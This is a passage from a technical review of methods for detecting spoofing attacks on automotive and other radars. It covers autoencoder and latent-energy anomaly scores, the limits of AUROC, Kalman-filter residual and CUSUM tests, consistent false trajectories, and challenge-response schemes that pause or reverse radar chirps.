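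The detection rate is the share of attacked measurements that score above the threshold. Attack-free data contains no information about it, so none of these procedures can guarantee a particular value.

### Compressing and rebuilding

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder E turns a measurement x into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder D tries to rebuild x from the code. Training on ordinary data adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error

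S(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The network compresses each radar measurement into a code too short to store every detail, so it can rebuild ordinary measurements well only by learning how their parts are related. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt measurements, and the same error later serves as the anomaly score.

Suppose each measurement lists an object's distance in two successive frames and its relative speed from the phase shift. For real objects at a steady speed, any two of these numbers determine the third, so a code of two numbers is enough. If a false object's distance falls by a metre between frames while its phase shift indicates no movement, the two-number code cannot represent the contradiction. The decoder then outputs three consistent numbers that differ from the measurement, and the reconstruction error is high. An autoencoder can therefore learn a check like the one Komissarov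 and Wool proposed without anyone programming it.

*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026), which deals with finding targets by radar, gives practical reasons for preferring reconstruction methods. These methods need no labels and little computing at test time, and engineers can set the threshold to meet a strict false alarm rate. Unfamiliar data tends to produce a high reconstruction error, but a network that has learned to rebuild many kinds of shapes may also rebuild a strange measurement quite well.

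Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, ran into this problem. They mounted a 60 GHz radar two metres up in offices and homes to detect moving objects other than walking people. They trained an autoencoder on 20,000 range-Doppler maps of four people walking in six rooms, then tested it in four other rooms because such networks tend to learn the room itself. The test data, which included no attacks, comprised 10,000 maps of people walking and 12,000 maps of other moving things, including a table fan, a toy car, swinging laundry and vacuum cleaners.

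An ordinary autoencoder that took in each map whole did rather poorly. Kahya and colleagues improved on it by cutting every map into four patches of 32 by 32 cells, and compressing and rebuilding each patch separately, which makes the network concentrate on local detail. They tried two anomaly scores. One was the average squared reconstruction error over the four patches. The other, the latent energy, ignored the rebuilt patches and used only their codes, each of which was a list of 128 numbers. It added the four codes together and combined the 128 totals into a single number:

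energy = log Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zⱼ is the j-th total. The largest totals dominate the result. Kahya and colleagues expected familiar maps to have lower energy because the network had trained only on people walking, but this is an empirical regularity and no theory guarantees it.

The latent energy gave the best result, with an AUROC of 90.72 per cent, against 88.84 per cent for the patch reconstruction error and 75.44 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder. It needs only the encoder, which takes up 641 kB, small enough for an embedded device. Kahya and colleagues also tested four methods from image recognition, each with three different networks, and the best combination came close, at 89.86 per cent. The worst scored 7.99 per cent, which means that it nearly always gave the walking people higher anomaly scores than the fans and vacuum cleaners.

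### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC of 90.72 per cent in Kahya and colleagues' test means that a randomly chosen map of another moving object scored higher than a randomly chosen map of a walking person about 91 times in 100. It doesn't mean that the detector was right 91 per cent of the time, because it didn't yet have a threshold.

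AUROC is useful for comparing scores because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on the mix of ordinary and unusual measurements in the test. Kahya and colleagues consider plain accuracy unreliable for this kind of task. But AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high to be acceptable in a car.

Two imaginary detectors with an AUROC of 0.907 can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false alarm rate. The first scores 81.4 per cent of attacks higher than any ordinary measurement, but can't distinguish the rest from ordinary data. The second gives every attack the same score, which 9.3 per cent of ordinary measurements exceed. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the first catches about 82 per cent of attacks and the second catches none. A third detector with the same AUROC, whose ordinary and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, would catch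 about 32 per cent. A study of a safety system should therefore report the detection rate at a stated, low false alarm rate as well as the AUROC.

### Learning the relations between data fields

Cohen, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *RadArnomaly*, reported both rates, but for a different kind of radar. They protected the stream of messages that large radars tracking aircraft, ships or missiles send to a control system. Each message describes one detected object at one moment. An attacker who has broken into the radar's computer or network could alter these messages. This attack involves no false radio signal, so it isn't spoofing in the sense used for car radar.

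The data contained 90,243 messages from four working radars. The autoencoder used 27 fields from each message. Ten were categories, such as the type of object and whether it was hostile, and 17 were numbers related to the object's positions. The network compressed the fields into a middle layer of 10 units and then reconstructed all 27. An altered category should then conflict with the other fields. Each object's anomaly score was an average over all the messages about it, and the threshold was the highest score among the attack-free validation objects. A second network predicted the time until the next message, to detect missing ones.

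The recordings contained no attacks, so Cohen and colleagues simulated them. In every message about an object, they changed one category to another valid value chosen at random. They report an average detection rate of 88 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1.59 per cent for these alterations, and 92 per cent and 2.2 per cent for dropped messages.

The detailed results for altered messages are less tidy. They depend on which recordings the network trained on, as these averages over the three altered categories show:

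| Training data | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three other radars | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| The first 90% of the tested radar's own recording | 81.3% | 1.6% |
| Three other radars and the first 10% of the tested radar's recording | 74.3% | 9.0% |

The headline figures of 88 and 1.59 per cent therefore seem to come from two different tests, and no single test achieved both. In the last row, adding data from the tested radar made both rates worse, which is odd, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain why. The same figures appear in their 2022 journal version.

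A typical radar of this kind sends 400 messages a minute, so a false alarm rate of 2 per cent would flag eight of them. The 2021 version calls this practical for an operator or an automatic system. A rate of 9 per cent would flag 36 a minute, and a driver could not deal with the alarms in either case.

The experiment shows that a network can learn how the fields of a radar message are related and can detect a careless change to one of them. Radio spoofing is likely to be harder to detect this way, because a false object's distance, speed and signal strength can all be consistent with each other.

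### Few successors on car radar

These three studies date from 2020 to 2023, and little work on car radar has followed them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, includes a table of sensor defences in which the work on radar spoofing dates from 2020 and 2021, including that of Sun and colleagues, while the entries for satellite navigation run to 2025. *Mitigating Cybersecurity Attacks on Automotive Radar Systems* (Kahlert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses car radar, but its method changes the transmitted signal rather than learning what ordinary signals look like. Later work on the methods of Kahya and colleagues turned to detecting people's presence and activities indoors. *FARE* (2025), for example, uses radar to recognise faces and reject unfamiliar ones.

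Shui and colleagues built a more closely related detector for a roadside station and trained its classifiers without examples of attacks. They sorted ordinary trajectories into groups and trained one classifier for each group, using the other groups as stand-ins for abnormal data. A classifier for lane changes, for example, learns to reject trajectories that go straight on. The classifiers therefore have counterexamples to learn from, which a one-class method lacks, but these are all ordinary trajectories.

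The most developed recent model comes from the railways. Stelzer, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment*, worked with a radar that points at the track bed and measures a train's speed. It transmits on a fixed frequency, so its output is a spectrum of Doppler shifts with no distances. Their network takes a speed v and predicts what the spectrum should look like at that speed. For each of 2,048 frequencies, it gives an expected value μₖ(v) and a variance σₖ²(v) for the logarithm of the signal's magnitude, yₖ. The mismatch with a measured spectrum is

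J(v) = ½ × average of [(yₖ − μₖ(v))²/σₖ²(v) + log σₖ²(v)]

where the average gives more weight to strong frequencies. The squared term counts a deviation as serious only if it is large compared with the usual variation at that frequency. The logarithm penalises the network for predicting a huge variance everywhere, which would excuse any deviation. The anomaly score is the smallest mismatch over 1,389 candidate speeds. A high score therefore means that the spectrum doesn't look right for any speed the train could have.

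Stelzer and colleagues trained the model on 200,000 undisturbed spectra from 20 routes. They tested it on 20,000 spectra from 10 other routes, with and without disturbances added by computer. The disturbance most like a false object was an extra peak. When this peak had a tenth of the original signal's energy, the model detected it with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.629 for spectral entropy, a standard measure of how evenly energy spreads over the frequencies. The model could barely detect weak noise, with an AUROC of 0.646. For the strongest extra peaks, measuring how much energy lay away from the estimated speed gave 0.991, slightly better than the model's 0.986. The model was most useful when the disturbance was too faint for this simple check.

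The model could also help the radar recover from a disturbance. With the strongest extra peaks, a neural network that estimated the speed directly was wrong by 12.5 m/s on average, while the speed that best matched the expected spectrum was wrong by 0.46 m/s. On undisturbed data, the direct estimate was better, with an error of 0.15 m/s compared with 0.34 m/s.

This is good evidence that a model trained only on ordinary radar data can recognise several disturbances absent from its training data, but weaker evidence that it can recognise attacks. Stelzer and colleagues based their disturbances on natural effects such as indirect reflections and interference, and have yet to test real ones. The score also doesn't use phase. And a train's radar signals are much easier to model than a car's, because all the echoes come from the track bed and a single number, the speed, explains most of the received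 signal. A model for a car would have to allow for any number of objects at different distances, speeds and angles.

### Unusual does not mean malicious

An attack is only one possible reason for a high anomaly score. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders*, Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to recognise radar noise and clutter, so the anomalies were the targets that the radar was supposed to find. In *Radar Health Monitoring Using Anomaly Detection*, Divanon, Lavigne and colleagues (2026) used anomaly detection for radar maintenance, where an anomaly suggests a failing part. In the test by Kahya and colleagues, flagging a robot vacuum cleaner counted as a success, but a spoofing detector would raise a false alarm if it flagged a harmless object that was missing from its training data.

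A car's radar can encounter all these causes. SecForCARs' *Anomaly Detection in Radar Data*, a project description from Ulm University, also lists reflective surfaces.

Arguably, a car should trust its radar less whenever the output is implausible, whether the cause is an attacker, a crash barrier or a broken antenna. This is a reasonable argument for using anomaly scores to measure reliability, as Stelzer and colleagues do, but a less convincing one for using them to detect spoofing. A car that disregards its radar after every anomaly will lose a useful sensor where reflections are most complicated, and an attacker could disable the radar just by triggering the alarm.

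Engineers can also add unusual but harmless signals to the training data, such as those recorded in tunnels and heavy traffic. This reduces false alarms but widens the range of signals that the detector accepts. If the detector learns to treat faint, misplaced copies of real cars as ordinary, it will also tend to accept a spoofed object that resembles such a copy.

The studies described here don't show how often their detectors would confuse an attack with a harmless oddity. Sun and colleagues tested attacks but report no results for unusual scenes without an attack, while Kahya and colleagues tested unusual objects but no attacks. A test for car radar would need to include attacked signals, routine driving, and rare but harmless scenes, with a separate alarm rate for each.

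## Predicting the next measurement

A detector can also check a measurement against what the radar reported a moment earlier. If a car was 50 m ahead and the gap was closing at 5 m/s, the car should be half a metre closer a tenth of a second later. The detector predicts the next measurement and calculates the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. If the residual is much larger than ordinary errors would produce, the detector raises an alarm.

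Engineers have used this idea for more than four decades to find faulty equipment. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes how security researchers adopted it. In one example, opening a valve to fill a water tank should raise the water level. If the sensor reading doesn't rise, either something has broken or someone has interfered. But engineers designed fault detection for breakdowns and accidents, which, unlike an attacker, can't adapt to the detector. *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) reviews the field again.

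Much of the evidence comes from industrial plants, where prediction is easier than on a road. A plant's monitor receives the commands sent to valves and pumps as well as the sensor readings, and Urbina and colleagues found that models using both did better than models using the readings alone. A car can measure its own speed and steering, but not how the driver ahead is using the pedals. Radar methods are also hard to compare. Le and Le built their benchmark because researchers had no standard, reproducible way to test radar trackers under attack.

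### The Kalman filter and its residual

The usual forecasting tool is the Kalman filter, which Baidu Apollo already uses to track objects. For each object, the filter stores estimates of the distance d and the relative speed v, which is negative when the gap is closing. It also stores how uncertain these estimates are.

In the prediction step, the filter moves the estimate forward by the time T between measurements:

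d⁻ = d + vT

The raised minus sign marks a value calculated before the new measurement arrives. The simplest version predicts that the speed will stay the same. The uncertainty grows in this step, partly because v is not exactly right and partly because the other driver may brake or accelerate. The variance of the predicted distance is p.

In the update step, the radar measures a distance y, and the filter calculates the residual r = y − d⁻. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

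d = d⁻ + Kr, where K = p/(p + R)

R is the variance of the radar's measurement error. If the prediction is uncertain and the radar is precise, K is close to 1 and the filter follows the measurement. If the radar is noisy, K is small and the filter mostly keeps its prediction. A full filter also corrects the speed estimate, using matrices in place of p, R and K.

The detector doesn't need a new model, because the filter already provides the expected spread of the residual. Its anomaly score is the normalised squared residual:

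z = r²/(p + R)

If the car is 50 m away and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the predicted distance after 0.1 s is 49.5 m. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4 m and the measurement error has one of 0.3 m, the residual has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 m. A radar reading of 49.2 m gives a residual of −0.3 m and a score of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, which is unremarkable because more than half of ordinary readings would miss by at least as much. A reading of 48.0 m gives a residual of −1.5 m and a score of 2.25/0.25 = 9.

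When the errors follow a bell curve, z has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and only 1 per cent of ordinary scores exceed 6.63. With this threshold, the reading of 48.0 m raises an alarm and the reading of 49.2 m passes. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives the general form for m measured quantities, in which z averages m without an attack. For distance and speed together, the 1 per cent threshold is 9.21.

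Real radar errors don't always follow a bell curve. For example, the strongest echo from a lorry may jump from its rear bumper to an axle several metres further on. Engineers would therefore check the theoretical threshold against attack-free recordings, as with any other anomaly score.

A 1 per cent threshold also produces frequent false alarms. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, a 2017 paper on setting such thresholds, gives the false alarm rate as the inverse of the average run length, which is the average number of measurements from one false alarm to the next. At 1 per cent the run length is 100 measurements, so a radar that measures ten times a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds, on average, for each object it tracks. To cut this to one an hour per object, the threshold has to rise to about 17.6, at which point the reading of 48.0 m also passes.

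### Readings that fail, and objects with no history

Filtering alone doesn't protect the estimate. In the example K is 0.64, so if the filter accepts the reading of 48.0 m, its estimate drops from 49.5 m to about 48.5 m. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses a similar calculation to show that a false reading of a car's own speed can push the Kalman estimate over a safety limit while the true speed is below it.

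One remedy is to test each reading before using it. The receiver in *Spoofing attack detection in dynamic channels with imperfect CSI* (2021) checks whether radio messages come from the right sender, and it updates its Kalman filter only if the reading passes a chi-squared test. A car radar that worked this way would discard the 48.0 m reading and keep its prediction of 49.5 m.

Ignoring readings is risky when the motion of the vehicle ahead really has changed. Suppose its driver brakes at 8 m/s². In the first tenth of a second, the distance departs from the prediction by only 4 cm, but the relative speed changes by 0.8 m/s. If the model makes too little allowance for braking, the detector rejects the true speed and keeps predicting from an old one, so the next true reading is even further from the prediction. This would happen during hard braking, when the car most needs its radar. A larger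 allowance avoids this by increasing p, but that also lowers the score of every false reading.

The residual test also needs both an existing track and a new measurement. A false object that suddenly appears has no earlier measurements from which to predict its first one, and real objects can appear suddenly too, for instance when a van changes lane and uncovers the car in front of it. If an attack removes an object, there is no new measurement to compare with the prediction. The tracker can detect that an expected object is missing, but real cars also drop out of radar data for a frame or two without an attack.

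### Agreement between distance and speed

An FMCW radar measures speed from the phase shift within a frame, independently of the change in distance between frames. A detector can therefore compare the two:

e = (dₖ − dₖ₋ₙ)/(nT) − v

Here dₖ is the latest measured distance, dₖ₋ₙ is the distance measured n frames earlier, and v is the speed calculated from the phase shift and averaged over the same period. For a real object, e should be close to zero.

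Using more frames makes a disagreement between measured distance and speed much easier to detect. With an error of 0.3 m in each distance and frames 0.1 s apart, the speed calculated from two successive frames has a standard deviation of about 4.2 m/s. If a false object's measured distance decreases at 5 m/s while its phase shift indicates no movement, the disagreement is only 1.2 standard deviations, which is not unusual. Over ten frames, the error in the calculated speed falls to about 0.42 m/s, and the same disagreement is nearly 12 standard deviations. A Kalman filter that uses both distance and speed makes much the same comparison automatically.

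Real objects can fail the check if the detector does not correct for ambiguous speed measurements before making comparisons. The radar that Sun and colleagues used could measure speeds only up to about 36 m/s without ambiguity. If two cars approach each other at 30 m/s each, the phase shift wraps round, and the radar measures the oncoming car as moving away at about 13 m/s.

Early spoofing demonstrations falsified distance but did not change the speed measured from the phase shift, so this check would have exposed them. Komissarov and Wool have since falsified both quantities together in the laboratory, so passing the check is no longer good evidence that an object is real. It is still worth having because it needs almost no extra resources and forces an attacker to make the two quantities consistent.

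### Neighbouring sensors and sudden changes

A prediction can also come from the sensor next door. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a method called STAnDS for sensors that measure distance by timing echoes, including radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. Its spatial part uses several sensors in a row, all measuring the same object. If the object is straight ahead of sensor 2, and sensor 1 is a distance a to the side, Pythagoras' theorem predicts the reading of sensor 2 from that of sensor 1:

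ŝ₂ = √(s₁² − a²)

The detector adds up the absolute differences between such predictions and the actual readings, and raises an alarm if the total is too large. The temporal part compares each sensor's successive readings and flags any change larger than expected. Higgins and colleagues included it because attackers have evaded purely spatial checks in other systems.

The method was tested only in simulation. Three sensors measured an object about 10 m away, and each reading contained a random error of 0 to 0.1 m. Over 500 runs without an attack, the total residual averaged about 0.13 m, with a standard deviation of 0.072 m. The limit was set two standard deviations above the average, at 0.27 m, which was estimated to give false alarms in about 5 per cent of runs.

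In the simulated attacks, one sensor at a time reported either 0.1 m, as if something were right in front of it, or 100 m, as if the object had vanished. Both the residual and the change between readings jumped visibly. Higgins and colleagues give no detection rates, but the attacks were too crude for a high rate to mean much. An error of 9.9 m is more than 36 times the limit, and a reading of 0.1 m is geometrically impossible for sensor 1 because the object is at least a metre away.

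The spatial check would be harder to use on real cars. The simulation treats the object as a single point, but two radars a metre apart may receive their strongest echoes from different parts of a vehicle, and the distances to those parts can easily differ by more than 0.27 m. The check also assumes that the attack doesn't change all the readings consistently. Higgins and colleagues found the temporal limit difficult to set, because a detector that dismisses sudden changes might prevent the car from braking for a real obstacle. A harmless event, such as a leaf covering the sensor, can also cause a sudden change. They planned to try the checks on real sensors.

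### Filters that follow slow changes

Ordinary measurements drift as equipment warms up and surroundings change, so a fixed prediction goes out of date. Roth and Sezgin (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Sensing Security*, compared three light methods of keeping it current, using Wi-Fi signals. The simplest predicts the average of the last 200 measurements. The second, which they call autoregressive, updates a running prediction:

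ŷ(t) = αy(t − 1) + (1 − α)ŷ(t − 1)

Here y is the measurement, ŷ the prediction, and α the weight given to the newest measurement. The third is a Kalman filter, which can be more accurate but needs estimates of more quantities, such as the measurement noise.

Phase noise, which shifts the phase of each measurement at random, would make otherwise identical signals look different. Roth and Sezgin therefore rotate each new measurement to match the prediction as closely as possible before comparing the two. A common phase shift then has no effect on the score.

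Roth and Sezgin give suspicious readings less weight than ordinary ones (0.001 compared with 0.02) instead of discarding them. If the filter discarded them and the background noise rose permanently, it would treat every later reading as an anomaly and never recover. They took a measurement about every 0.2 s, so the autoregressive prediction would move halfway to a new level in about 7 seconds if the detector regarded that level as ordinary, but would need more than two minutes if it regarded the level as suspicious.

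Roth and Sezgin's anomaly was a person walking through an office, and the detector acted as an eavesdropper trying to notice the movement. Two Wi-Fi routers stood about 4.5 m apart, one of them outside the room. All three methods detected movement in the nearer room well when given suitable measurements, especially measures of how much the signal fluctuated. With some of these, the Kalman filter also detected the person entering and leaving a second room, with a few false alarms. Combining ten measurement periods gave smoother results but a slightly longer delay. They show timelines of when each method detected movement, but don't report detection or false alarm rates.

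Every method took less than 2 ms per measurement on the test computer, and the autoregressive and Kalman versions took under 0.02 ms, so computing time is unlikely to rule out such filters in a car. Tolerance of temperature changes was also a design goal, but the reported experiment doesn't include any.

A filter that adapts to slow changes will adapt to them whatever their cause. If a false measurement drifts no faster than the equipment normally does, the residual contains little to distinguish it from ordinary drift. Engineers can limit the prediction's total drift, but to set that limit they need to know how far ordinary drift can go.

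### A false history that is consistent

The main limit of prediction is that it tests whether measurements are consistent with each other, so it can miss false measurements that are. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) explains that an anomaly detector learns which trajectories are possible, but a road allows many besides the one the vehicle took. If an attack replaces the data for the true trajectory with data for another possible one, the detector has no basis for flagging it. The error in the estimated position can then be as large as the distance between the two trajectories.

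This is the lookalike problem applied to a whole sequence. Using more past measurements makes imitation harder, since they all have to agree, but doesn't rule it out.

An experiment with a camera-based system shows how much difference consistency can make. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWorldModel, a world model (a neural network that predicts how a scene will change). It reduces each camera image to a list of numbers and predicts the next image's list from the current one and the planned action. The difference between the predicted and actual lists, called surprise, works like a residual. In the test, the model controlled a simulated agent pushing a T-shaped block, and altered images made the block appear elsewhere.

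Bhosikar and colleagues measured surprise on 498 short clips, with a threshold that gave false alarms on 5 per cent of unaltered ones. When only a single image was false, surprise rose to between 23 and 116 times its normal level, depending on how strongly they had altered the image, and the detector caught every case. When all the images were false in a consistent way, surprise rose only 3.4 to 5.6 times. The detector then caught 44, 57 and 59 per cent of clips for the three strengths of alteration. (Their text gives the lowest figure as 42 per cent.)

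The detector missed around half of the consistent sequences. Had they been perfect, it would have caught only about 5 per cent. These percentages don't carry over to radar, because the experiment used simulated camera images and the attackers had full access to the network that processed them. But the reason consistent sequences were harder to detect than single false images does apply to radar. A single false image conflicts with the true images before and after it, whereas in a consistent sequence the neighbouring images are also false and fit with it.

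Surprise also failed completely to detect a false goal image, which shows where the block should end up. The model never predicts this image, so there is no prediction to compare it with. A newly appearing radar object is similarly hard to check, though later measurements of it can be tested against the first.

Fang and colleagues respond to the trajectory problem by adding a second prediction. After the anomaly detector runs, their system uses readings it has already accepted to predict what a sensor that isn't under attack should report next. It rejects a reading if the difference from this prediction falls outside a range that contains 99.9 per cent of the differences in attack-free data. The prediction doesn't depend on a majority vote, so in principle the system can cope when most sensors are false.

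Fang and colleagues tested this check on simulated vehicle trajectories, with up to 50 sensors tracking the same vehicle. When 40 of the 50 reported false but possible trajectories, the error in the position estimate was the same, to the precision reported, as for an ideal system that knew which sensors to ignore. However, the false trajectories were chosen at random from other routes, so many of them probably differed from the true one by far more than the sensor noise, which would make them easier to detect. To counter attackers who know about the check, they added a test of how the accepted readings are distributed across the sensors. This reduced the worst damage when many sensors reported false data. A car with one forward radar cannot compare readings across many sensors and can rely only on its own past measurements.

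### Adding up small departures

Few false sequences will match the model perfectly, and a detector can collect the small discrepancies that remain. A single residual may be ambiguous, but repeated weak inconsistencies can amount to reliable evidence, as *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), which deals with satellite navigation, explains. The best-known way to add them up is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. In the version that Murguia and Ruths analyse, the detector updates a running total S after each score z:

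Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The constant b allows for ordinary errors. It has to be larger than the average score without an attack, which is 1 for a single measured quantity, or S will keep growing until it causes a false alarm. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later evidence.

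Suppose b is 1.5, τ is 8, and six successive scores are 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3. None exceeds the single-reading threshold of 6.63. The running total is 1.5, 2, 4.5, 4, 7.5 and then 9, which exceeds τ and raises an alarm at the sixth reading, 0.6 s after the start.

Some cumulative tests compare the probability of each score with and without an attack. This comparison can give a faster decision, but Murguia and Ruths avoid it because, like a signature, it depends on assumptions about the attack.

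Squaring the residual discards its sign, which is useful information. Ordinary errors fall on both sides of the prediction, so a long run of residuals on the same side is suspicious even if each is small. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) therefore describes a two-sided CUSUM, which looks for a shift in the average residual in either direction.

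The best evidence that using past residuals improves detection comes from a room-sized water treatment plant. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared a test on single residuals with a cumulative test, setting both to a false alarm probability of 1 per cent. Both tests detected false readings from an acidity sensor, but only the cumulative test raised an alarm when a pump kept running while its reported status was off.

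Urbina and colleagues then asked how much damage an attack could do without triggering either test. They measured how far the true water level could depart from the reported one, since the detection rate for such attacks is zero by definition, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. With the single-residual test, undetected attacks could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative test could prevent an overflow with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. It was clearly the better test, although the 170-minute figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight hours of attack-free operation, or roughly three false alarms.

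Neither test could delay an undetected attack indefinitely. In the acidity experiments, the best model increased the time before the water became dangerous from less than three minutes to more than five. A plant operator can use the extra minutes to investigate, but a car often has only seconds to respond.

The cost in delay is easiest to see in a test that averages the latest residuals. Suppose that each reading falls 0.3 m short of its prediction on average, like the harmless-looking 49.2 m in the earlier example, and that the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The average of n residuals has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so the shortfall stands out more clearly as n grows. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per test, the results are:

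| Readings averaged | Time needed | Chance of an alarm | Gap closed at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2.5% | 0.5 m |
| 10 | 1 s | 25% | 5 m |
| 25 | 2.5 s | 66% | 12.5 m |
| 50 | 5 s | 95% | 25 m |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the predictions stay correct. If a Kalman filter accepts the short readings, its predictions will start to move towards them and the residuals will shrink.

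*Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes the same trade-off for satellite navigation. Its detector sums scores over a time window, which makes it more sensitive and less likely to react to a single stray measurement, but a longer window delays the alarm.

The acceptable detection delay depends on the false scene. If a car ahead appears to drift slowly out of position, a few seconds may be acceptable. But in one scenario that Sun and colleagues tested, a false obstacle appeared less than two seconds ahead and the driving software triggered emergency braking. A test that needs 2.5 s of readings would raise its alarm after the car had started to brake. Engineers can run a single-reading test alongside a cumulative one to cover both cases, but each adds false alarms.

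## Checking echoes against a randomised transmission

A false object with a consistent history can pass a check on past measurements. A radar can apply a harder test by randomly changing the signal it transmits. A real echo is a delayed copy of that signal, so it changes too, while a false signal prepared without knowledge of the random choice does not change with it. Engineers call this challenge-response authentication, where the random choice is the challenge and the received signal is the response.

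In computer security, the other party usually answers a challenge by proving it knows a secret. A crash barrier can't do that because it only reflects whatever reaches it. In the radar version, the only secret is the radar's random choice, which stays secret only until the radar transmits it.

The anomaly detectors described so far are passive. They leave the transmission unchanged and compare a measurement x with p₀(x), its probability density in ordinary driving. The active check compares x with p₀(x | c), the density given the transmission setting c that the radar has just randomly chosen. A false signal can be probable under p₀(x) but very improbable under p₀(x | c).

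Neither approach needs examples of attacks. The active check also needs much less ordinary data, because it derives the expected echo from the radar's own transmission, although engineers still have to measure the background noise to set a threshold. However, they also have to alter a signal designed for measuring. Calatrava and colleagues note that varying a radar's signal can reduce coherence (the stable phase relationship between transmissions that speed measurement relies on) and requires careful control of timing and waveforms.

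### Pausing the transmission

The simplest random choice is whether to transmit at all. During a pause there should be no echoes, so any energy above the noise must come from another source. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues proposed this check for sensors in general in 2015, under the name PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication). During pauses, the detector averages the squared residuals r over T measurements and raises an alarm if

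(1/T) Σ r(t)² > θ

where θ is the threshold. This resembles the residual tests for tracked objects, but the prediction is silence, so the detector doesn't need a model of how vehicles move. The case studies in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) involve magnetic encoders and eavesdropping on RFID tags, with no test on radar.

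*Design of an Automotive Radar Sensor Firmware Resilient to Cyberattacks*, a 2020 conference paper by Toker, Alsweiss and colleagues, adapted the idea to FMCW radar. Their radar keeps its receiver on throughout a frame but transmits only half of the chirps, chosen afresh for each frame. In a silent chirp, the anomaly score is the strength of the received signal divided by the usual noise strength. In a transmitted chirp, the score measures how far the signal strength differs from the average of the other transmitted chirps. The highest score in the frame determines whether the radar raises an alarm.

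Toker and colleagues simulated a 77 GHz radar with 64 chirps per frame and a car 43 m ahead, running 1,000 cases for each strength of attack. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector raised no false alarms and missed no attacking signal that was at least three times as strong as the noise. It often missed weaker signals. They argue that these do little harm, but their simulations covered only the alarm and not what the radar would then report.

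Silencing half the chirps halves the echo energy the radar collects in each frame. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so if noise limits the radar, its maximum range shrinks by about 16 per cent.

Kapoor (2017), in *A Spatio-Temporal Approach to Mitigate Automotive Radar Spoofing Attacks*, tried to avoid interrupting the measurements. His proposed radar sends several beams at slightly different angles and frequencies and sorts them into groups. One beam in a group pauses while the others go on measuring, and the system ignores any group that returns too many suspicious readings. He compared this with PyCRA in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another. The typical errors in the measured distance (root mean square, in metres) were:

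| Method | No attack | 15-second attack | 40-second attack | Varying attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.1 | 10.8 | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| PyCRA, whole radar pauses | 19.0 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| One beam per group pauses | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

With no attack, PyCRA caused a larger error than any of the attacks caused on an undefended radar. This is a harsh test of pausing, however, because the simulated radar stopped measuring distance during each pause. In the design by Toker and colleagues, a pause lasts for a single chirp, and the other chirps in the frame still provide a distance. The table is therefore better evidence against long pauses than against pausing in general.

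Kapoor also measured how much of each attack the methods flagged. PyCRA flagged 62.5 per cent of the 15-second attack and 85 per cent of the 40-second one. If the unflagged part came at the start, PyCRA took about six seconds to detect each attack, as one would expect if it had to wait for its next pause. The beam method flagged 100 per cent of the first attack and 96 per cent of the second, but did no better than PyCRA on the varying attack, at 62.5 per cent.

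Kapoor acknowledges that his method fails if an attack affects every group, and that it works only on radars with multiple beams. Kapoor, Vora and Kang (2018) report in *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar* that the approach beat three others on detection and accuracy, again in simulation.

### Reversing the sweep

A radar can also keep transmitting and randomise whether each chirp rises or falls in frequency. Toker and Alsweiss (2020) proposed this in *Design of a Cyberattack Resilient 77 GHz Automotive Radar Sensor*, partly because a switched-off radar collects no data. In their design, half of the 128 chirps in each frame rise and half fall, in random order. There are more than 2 × 10³⁷ possible orders, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the whole pattern.

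Because an echo arrives late, its frequency is lower than the outgoing signal's when the chirp rises and higher when the chirp falls. A radar that records the mixed signal in two versions, a quarter of a cycle apart, can distinguish these cases as positive and negative beat frequencies. The software reverses the order of the samples from falling chirps, which makes their negative frequencies positive. All real echoes should then have positive beat frequencies, and the usual two Fourier transforms can produce the range-Doppler map.

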